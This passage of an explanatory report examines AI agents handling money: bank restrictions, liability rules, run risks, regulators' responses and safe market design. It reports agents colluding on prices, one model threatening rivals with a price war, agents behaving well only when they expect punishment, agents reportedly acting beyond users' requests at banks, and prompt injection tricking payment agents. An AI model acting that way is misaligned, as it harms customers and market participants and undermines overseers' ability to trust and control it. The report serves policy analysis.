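American stock exchanges already have circuit breakers. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. Even a very short pause may help. In the flash crash, prices began to recover after an automatic five-second halt on the Chicago futures exchange. But a badly designed circuit breaker can do harm. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after investors apparently rushed to sell before it halted trading. Agents that all knew the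 threshold and reasoned alike might rush to sell faster and more completely than people.

A circuit breaker also needs someone who can stop the whole market. Crypto trades at all hours on many exchanges and through smart contracts, and nobody can pause all of them. An exchange could suspend its own trading while lending pools kept selling their borrowers' collateral. Ordinary banks would also be at risk if their customers' agents all withdrew deposits at the same time.

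### Whether a market for agents can be made safe by design

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that people can still choose whether the economy of AI agents is designed or simply emerges, and how "permeable" it is, meaning how easily money and shocks can pass between it and the human economy. They think the present course leads to an accidental economy with few barriers. A crash among agents could then spread to people's savings and jobs.

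They would prefer a deliberately designed "sandbox economy". Agents acting for different people could start with equal budgets of a special currency and bid for scarce resources such as computing time, so that a rich user's agent would not automatically win. Designers could also reward agents for working towards a shared goal, such as a scientific one. Verifiable identities and records would let people hold an agent's owner responsible.

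*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) identifies three ways in which groups of agents can fail, which such a design has to guard against. The experiments above contain examples of each. In miscoordination, agents that want the same thing fail to cooperate, much as four Gemini sellers stuck to a price that hurt them all. In conflict, the agents' goals clash, as when Opus 5 threatened its rivals with a price war. In collusion, agents cooperate at other people's expense.

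The report also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, including network effects, selection pressures and problems of commitment. Agents may miss out on useful deals if they can't make binding promises, but the ability to make them could also let agents commit to a cartel or a threat. Smart contracts provide that ability, so adding them won't necessarily make a market safer.

Testing each model alone would miss much of this. In Lee's mixed markets, for example, two GPT sellers out of four were enough to prevent stable prices in nearly every case. A safe market therefore needs rules for the group as well as safe agents.

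Some experimental evidence suggests that rules can work. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested pairs of sellers that chose how much to produce, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to Lee's summary, an instruction not to collude had little effect, but a mechanism outside the models that enforced the rules reduced collusion. This fits events in the Arena, where the management punished nobody in July and Opus 4.8 had earlier behaved well, apparently because it expected punishment. It also suggests that some agents will behave well only while they believe somebody is enforcing the rules.

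Proposals for agent markets differ most over how much independence to give the agents. Xu wants them to be the economic equals of people, with their own wallets and no need for a human sponsor. Gong argues for "bounded autonomy", giving agents as many tasks as people can safely delegate while keeping them within a mandate and accountable to someone. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, would have separate institutions make the rules, do the work and judge the results, and would confiscate the deposits of agents that misbehave. Ruan works for the foundation behind the token that would pay for this system, and illustrates the design with a hypothetical case instead of an experiment.

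Gong's approach seems easier to defend on the present evidence, because enforcement needs someone to punish. Xu accepts that an agent can't be shamed or imprisoned, and would have it pledge its reputation as security. But ratings for agents are easy to fake, and an agent with a ruined reputation can start again at a new address. A cash deposit is a better guarantee, because the agent or whoever funds it has to pay a new one each time it starts again.

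A sandbox economy also has to be useful enough for people to join. Barriers that stop a crash from spreading to the wider economy would block many useful trades too, because people want agents that can buy real groceries and pay real suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a practical design to let some money through in a controlled way. Crypto makes that control harder, because two agents with wallets can trade directly outside the sandbox in a currency that its designers do not manage.

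## The bank restrictions of October 2026 and the regulators' responses

Most people who might want an agent to manage their money keep it in a bank rather than a crypto wallet. In autumn 2026 some of them gave agents the usernames and passwords for their accounts. Over about ten days in October, several of the largest American banks and brokerages blocked these agents, said they already did, or announced terms that put the risk on the customer.

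The trigger was probably Muse, a personal assistant from Meta that can renew insurance, chase refunds and shop online. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports that people have downloaded Muse more than 10 million times since its American launch in September.

### What the banks noticed

An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do whatever the customer can. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains that the bank's systems can't tell the agent from the customer and keep no separate record of the agent's actions. But an industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block agents' transactions, according to Gulf News. Banks may well detect the less sophisticated agents, but they can't know how many others they miss.

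The most alarming claims come from unnamed people cited by Axios, which reported on 22 October that some agents had tried to do things their users had not asked for and that some had contacted bank call centres. International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that Reuters, citing two sources of its own, reported only that banks were blocking agents. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

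The only public number comes from the brokerage Charles Schwab. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it blocks attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. That is very few for a firm with tens of millions of accounts.

In October there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money this way. *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*, an opinion piece in Singapore's Business Times from after mid-November, warns of losses but doesn't describe an actual one. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because an agent's mistake looks like the customer's own payment in the bank's records.

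The firms' measures differ, and so does the evidence for them.

| Firm | Restriction | Who said so | What an outside agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No logging in with a customer's password, and no moving money | Chief executive Jamie Dimon, 13 October, and a spokeswoman | Read balances through approved services such as Plaid |
| Bank of America | Limited access to consumer deposits until it is clear who is liable | Chief executive Brian Moynihan, 14 October | Read balances through approved connections |
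| Citi | No logging in and no transactions | The bank, 16 October | Read some data through approved services |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Wurster, 16 October | Nothing yet through Schwab's own connections; it is developing read-only ones |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun to block outside agents | Unnamed sources | Not reported |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but the customer bears the risk | Its terms, in force since 24 November | Act in the account, unless the bank cuts it off |

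### A bill for 200 dollars

Suppose a customer gives an agent her password and tells it to pay a $200 electricity bill, and it sends $2,000. The electricity company will probably return the extra $1,800 or credit it to her next bills. If the company refuses, she may ask her bank for the money.

In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. If a thief steals a consumer's password, the consumer loses at most 50 dollars if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and normally at most 500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if a bank statement shows the theft and she does not report it within 60 days.

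These limits don't help much with the electricity bill. Regulation E does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to her account, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. According to the official commentary, this applies even when the person goes beyond her instructions. If she had given her password to a nephew who sent 2,000 dollars instead of 200, the bank would not have to refund her.

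The regulation defines a "person" as a human or an organisation, so an agent, unlike a nephew, does not count as one. A court could decide that she gave access to the company running the agent, which is a person, and that the exception therefore applies. Or it could treat the agent as her tool, like a web browser, and decide that she made the payment herself. She probably loses the 1,800 dollars either way. She could also report the payment as an error, which the bank would have to investigate, but the bank did send the amount it was told to.

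Small changes to the story change the result. If she tells the bank on Monday that the agent no longer has her permission, and the agent makes a payment on Tuesday, the bank should bear the loss. If a thief steals her password from the agent's maker and logs in himself, the ordinary limits probably apply, because she never gave the thief access. A prompt injection is harder to classify, because a criminal chose the payment but an agent she had given access made it.

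The new terms favour the banks. Wells Fargo treats every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised and accepts no duty to monitor agents. Under Chase's agreement from 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. For the electricity bill, these terms mostly repeat what Regulation E already implies. But the law behind the regulation doesn't let consumers sign away their rights, so neither bank could safely rely on its terms against a customer who had already told it that she had withdrawn the agent's permission. The National Law Review advises banks to make sure they can act on such a notice, for example by changing the login details. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, so the contract matters more for a firm whose agent overpays.

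Britain protects customers better against fraud but has a similar gap for mistakes. Payment firms must reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending money. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, up to a total of 85,000 pounds, and the law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that their exposure could be significant if regulators took a similar approach to agents. Such a scheme would not help a customer whose agent mistakenly overpaid a real electricity company. British law also requires the customer's explicit consent to a payment, and Payment Expert (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to an agent acting on its own.

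### Security and cheap deposits

The banks say they want to protect their customers, but they would also lose a good deal of income if agents moved customers' money to wherever it earned most. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) gives the average interest rate on American checking accounts as 0.1%, while alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 in its account earns about $10 a year and could earn at least $330. Few people bother to move their money, but an agent could do it every day.

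JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold 1.6 trillion dollars in deposits that pay no interest. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo calculated that paying 3% on this money would cost them 47 billion dollars a year, close to half of their combined earnings. That figure is best read as an upper limit, because people and firms presumably keep some of this money on hand to pay upcoming bills. *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (Mukherjee, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that 65 billion dollars of deposit income is at risk worldwide.

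The security motive is still real. Giving a password to outside software was a bad idea before Muse existed, and JPMorgan had a similar dispute with data services such as Plaid. The head of Singapore's financial regulator, who has no cheap deposits to protect, also tells people not to share their logins with AI agents. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* quotes him explaining that a bank can't tell whether an agent has the customer's full authority or is following its instructions.

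Security is a better explanation for why the banks won't let agents use customers' passwords than for why they won't let outside agents move money at all. A bank could offer agents a separate login that pays only known billers, up to a daily limit. Schwab is building a separate connection for agents but won't let them start transactions through it. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is working on its own tool for moving idle cash, called Smart Cash. The wish to keep deposits very likely plays some part in these decisions. The motive will be easier to judge once secure connections exist, because security would not explain well why a bank lets agents pay bills but not transfer savings to a competitor.

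Banks could also want to control agents' access so that they can charge for it. A 2024 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would have required banks to share account data, free of charge, with services their customers had approved. A court blocked enforcement, and the bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. The National Law Review predicts that if the revised rule allows reasonable fees, banks will have a legal basis and a financial incentive to give agents access through an approved connection.

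### How agents could speed up a bank run

Banks lend out most of the money they take in, so no bank can repay all its depositors at once. Suppose a bank has 10 billion dollars in deposits and 1 billion in cash, and can raise another billion a day by borrowing or selling bonds. If a rumour leads customers to withdraw 5% of the deposits each day, or 500 million dollars, the bank can keep paying for some time while it shows that the rumour is false.

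Now suppose agents manage 30% of the deposits, and they all see the rumour and decide within the hour to withdraw the money. The bank must pay out 3 billion dollars but has only 1 billion. It may have to sell loans at a loss to raise the rest, and could fail even though the rumour was false.

Bank runs are already fast without agents. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew 42 billion dollars in one day in March 2023, about a quarter of its deposits, mostly through online banking. Those customers had to hear the news and decide to act, whereas an agent can do both while its owner is asleep.

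The American government insures up to 250,000 dollars per depositor at each bank, so most households don't lose money when a bank fails, and a sensible agent should have little reason to join a run. A well-designed agent might even make runs less likely by keeping every balance below that limit. But an agent that can move money for free may still leave to avoid even a small chance of a few days' inconvenience. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chia Der Jiun, who heads the Singaporean regulator, expects agents to move money for smaller differences in benefit than people would.

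The October restrictions would slow such a run but not prevent it. An agent with read-only access can still wake its owner with a message recommending a transfer, which the owner can make with a few taps. Daily limits on transfers would slow both people and agents. A complete halt, like the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, would be riskier for a single bank, because its depositors fear losing access to their money.

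### An examiner's guide in Washington

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, published a guide for its examiners on AI in banks. The OCC had left AI agents out of its April guidance on the models banks use, on the grounds that they were new and changing quickly. The November guide covers agents, but only those that banks use themselves, and it doesn't settle who pays when a customer's agent sends 2,000 dollars instead of 200.

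The guide's approach to risk is still useful for thinking about agents with money. It sorts AI systems more by what they are allowed to do and how bad a failure would be than by how advanced they are. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports the guide's example that a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The guide also considers whether somebody can reverse the action, which would put an agent with a crypto wallet near the top of the scale.

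PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that, under the guide, a person who just clicks "approve" doesn't count as oversight. Reviewers need the skills, the facts and the power to stop the system. The same objection applies to Bank of America's hope that a human will approve money leaving an account. A customer who has approved forty correct payments may not read the forty-first closely enough to notice an extra zero.

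The guide creates no new rules, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to grade themselves against it. It matters because older laws already apply to banks' use of AI. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that a bank whose AI mishandles a money-laundering alert may break the same law as a bank whose employee mishandles one. American regulators have so far said much less about customers' agents. The Paypers reports that the regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and thought the law on authorisation and liability might need clarifying.

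### Questions for firms in London

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its guidance on 24 November, the day Meta launched Muse in Britain. It covers both firms' own agents and those of their customers. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

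This list of questions does not resolve the case of the 2,000-dollar payment. The FCA is firmer about who must obey existing rules. A bank and its senior managers remain responsible for AI they buy from somebody else, and a technology company may need the FCA's authorisation if its agent provides payment services or financial advice. That requirement could apply to the companies that make the agents, unlike the American banks' new terms. The FCA's sanctions include fines, bans on individuals and prosecution, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

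The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA isn't asking for new powers yet. The regulator plans a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability, and will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-miss reports would be valuable because the public evidence from October is mostly anonymous remarks and one brokerage's weekly count.

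### Singapore's "Know Your Agent" plan

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has gone furthest in working out how to let agents make payments. In July 2026 it published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, a paper developed with eight companies, including JPMorgan, Circle and Visa. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, the paper proposes checking an agent's identity, permissions and limits before it pays rather than afterwards. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that the paper is a proposal and creates no obligations.

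On 19 November Chia announced the next stage, a shared protocol called "Know Your Agent", named after the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. The protocol would let a bank see which agent it is dealing with, whom the agent represents, what it may do, where it came from and how reliable it is. The bank could then set its own terms and give the agent a secure channel, so the customer would not have to share a password.

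If the electricity customer's mandate allowed payments of up to 250 dollars to her electricity company, the bank's software would refuse to send 2,000 dollars, and nobody would have to argue about who was liable. The software would still pay 240 dollars for a 200-dollar bill, or pay a false invoice if a fraudster had persuaded the customer to approve the wrong payee. Google's AP2 mandates have much the same strength and weakness. The information on reliability may be the hardest part, because ratings for agents have been easy to fake on public registries.

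MAS will also set up a supervised trial that combines agents with programmable money. In one part, an agent would watch a company's bank balances and upcoming payments and move tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits recorded as digital tokens. In the other, customers' agents would pay with tokenised deposits or stablecoins. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* says that companies would set the agents' mandates and banks would decide which instructions to accept.

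### An account designed for agents

Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company, already sells something similar to businesses. Its Account for Agent was introduced in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity in real time. The business sets the agent's permissions and can step in to overrule it, though the headline makes the agent sound like the bank's customer.

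Ant also promises to cover all losses when a malicious prompt tricks an agent or the agent misreads an instruction. If a firm's agent misread a $200 invoice as $2,000, Ant would apparently cover the $1,800 overpayment, whereas Wells Fargo's terms make the customer bear it.

Ant can offer more generous terms because it knows which agent is acting and can stop it, so it can estimate the risk and include it in its prices. A bank whose customer has shared her password with an unknown agent can neither identify the agent nor stop it. The guarantee also gives Ant more reason to improve its monitoring than a bank has when its customers bear every loss. But somebody will have to decide whether an agent misread a clear instruction or correctly followed a vague one, and Ant has a financial interest in that decision.

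Agents with these accounts can pay each other as little as a millionth of a dollar, so they do not need a self-custody wallet to make tiny payments.

### Whether closed banks push agents towards crypto

A customer whose bank refuses her agent can easily get round the restriction by approving one transfer to a crypto exchange, buying USDC and sending it to a wallet that the agent controls. But she then loses most of her protection, because Regulation E has not been clearly extended to such wallets. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying the regulation to some stablecoin accounts, but withdrew the proposal that May.

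There is little evidence so far that many people are doing this. Real purchases by agents through x402 were tiny before October, and the restrictions are only weeks old. Good evidence would be a rise in transfers from the restricting banks to crypto exchanges, followed by payments from new agent wallets. Crypto payments might have grown without the restrictions, so their growth alone would not be good evidence.

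Mukherjee thinks the threat to banks from stablecoins has largely faded. He expects companies to use stablecoins to send money to countries with poor banking systems, and suggests that agents may prefer cheap state-backed networks such as Brazil's Pix and India's UPI. He is probably right about ordinary households, because landlords and electricity companies want dollars in a bank. Households' agents are more likely to use cards or the read-only connections that banks still allow.

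The restrictions don't change much for developers of self-funding agents. Their programs never had bank accounts, and the developers turned to crypto long before October because anyone can open a wallet without giving a name. The restrictions could matter more for a small business whose agent pays dozens of online suppliers, some of which already accept USDC.

### Which rules apply to an agent's wallet

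American money-laundering law has no special category for AI agents. It places duties on people and companies, so how those duties apply when an agent moves money depends on who holds the key and whose money it is.

A company that keeps its customers' keys generally counts as a money transmitter, a business that moves money for others. It must register and carry out the same checks as an exchange, whether a person or a program chooses the payments. When a customer sends 3,000 dollars or more, the company must normally pass on identifying details to the next financial firm. An agent's one-cent payments fall below that threshold.

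If the agent's own software holds the key and the agent only buys things for its operator, the operator has none of these duties. The operator must still obey sanctions law, which can impose civil penalties even on someone who didn't know the recipient was on a sanctions list. An agent that pays many strangers therefore exposes its operator to a risk the operator may never notice.

An agent that receives money from some people and sends it to others is much closer to a money transmitter. In 2019, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering unit, issued guidance that applies that label to automated blockchain applications that transmit money, to their owners or operators, or to both. The guidance works for an agent with a known operator, but not for one that nobody operates any more.

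The GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law of July 2025, mainly regulates the companies that issue the coins. When it takes effect, which is due to happen by 18 January 2027, issuers will count as financial institutions under money-laundering law and must be technically able to obey lawful orders to freeze or destroy coins. That should make it harder for Circle to say again, as it did in the Wisconsin case, that it has no technical means of cancelling stolen coins. The law also bans issuers from paying interest, which weakens one reason for an agent to move a household's savings into stablecoins, though some exchanges offer their own rewards.

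The law does not define makers of self-custody wallet software as digital asset service providers, so payments between these wallets can still avoid identity checks.
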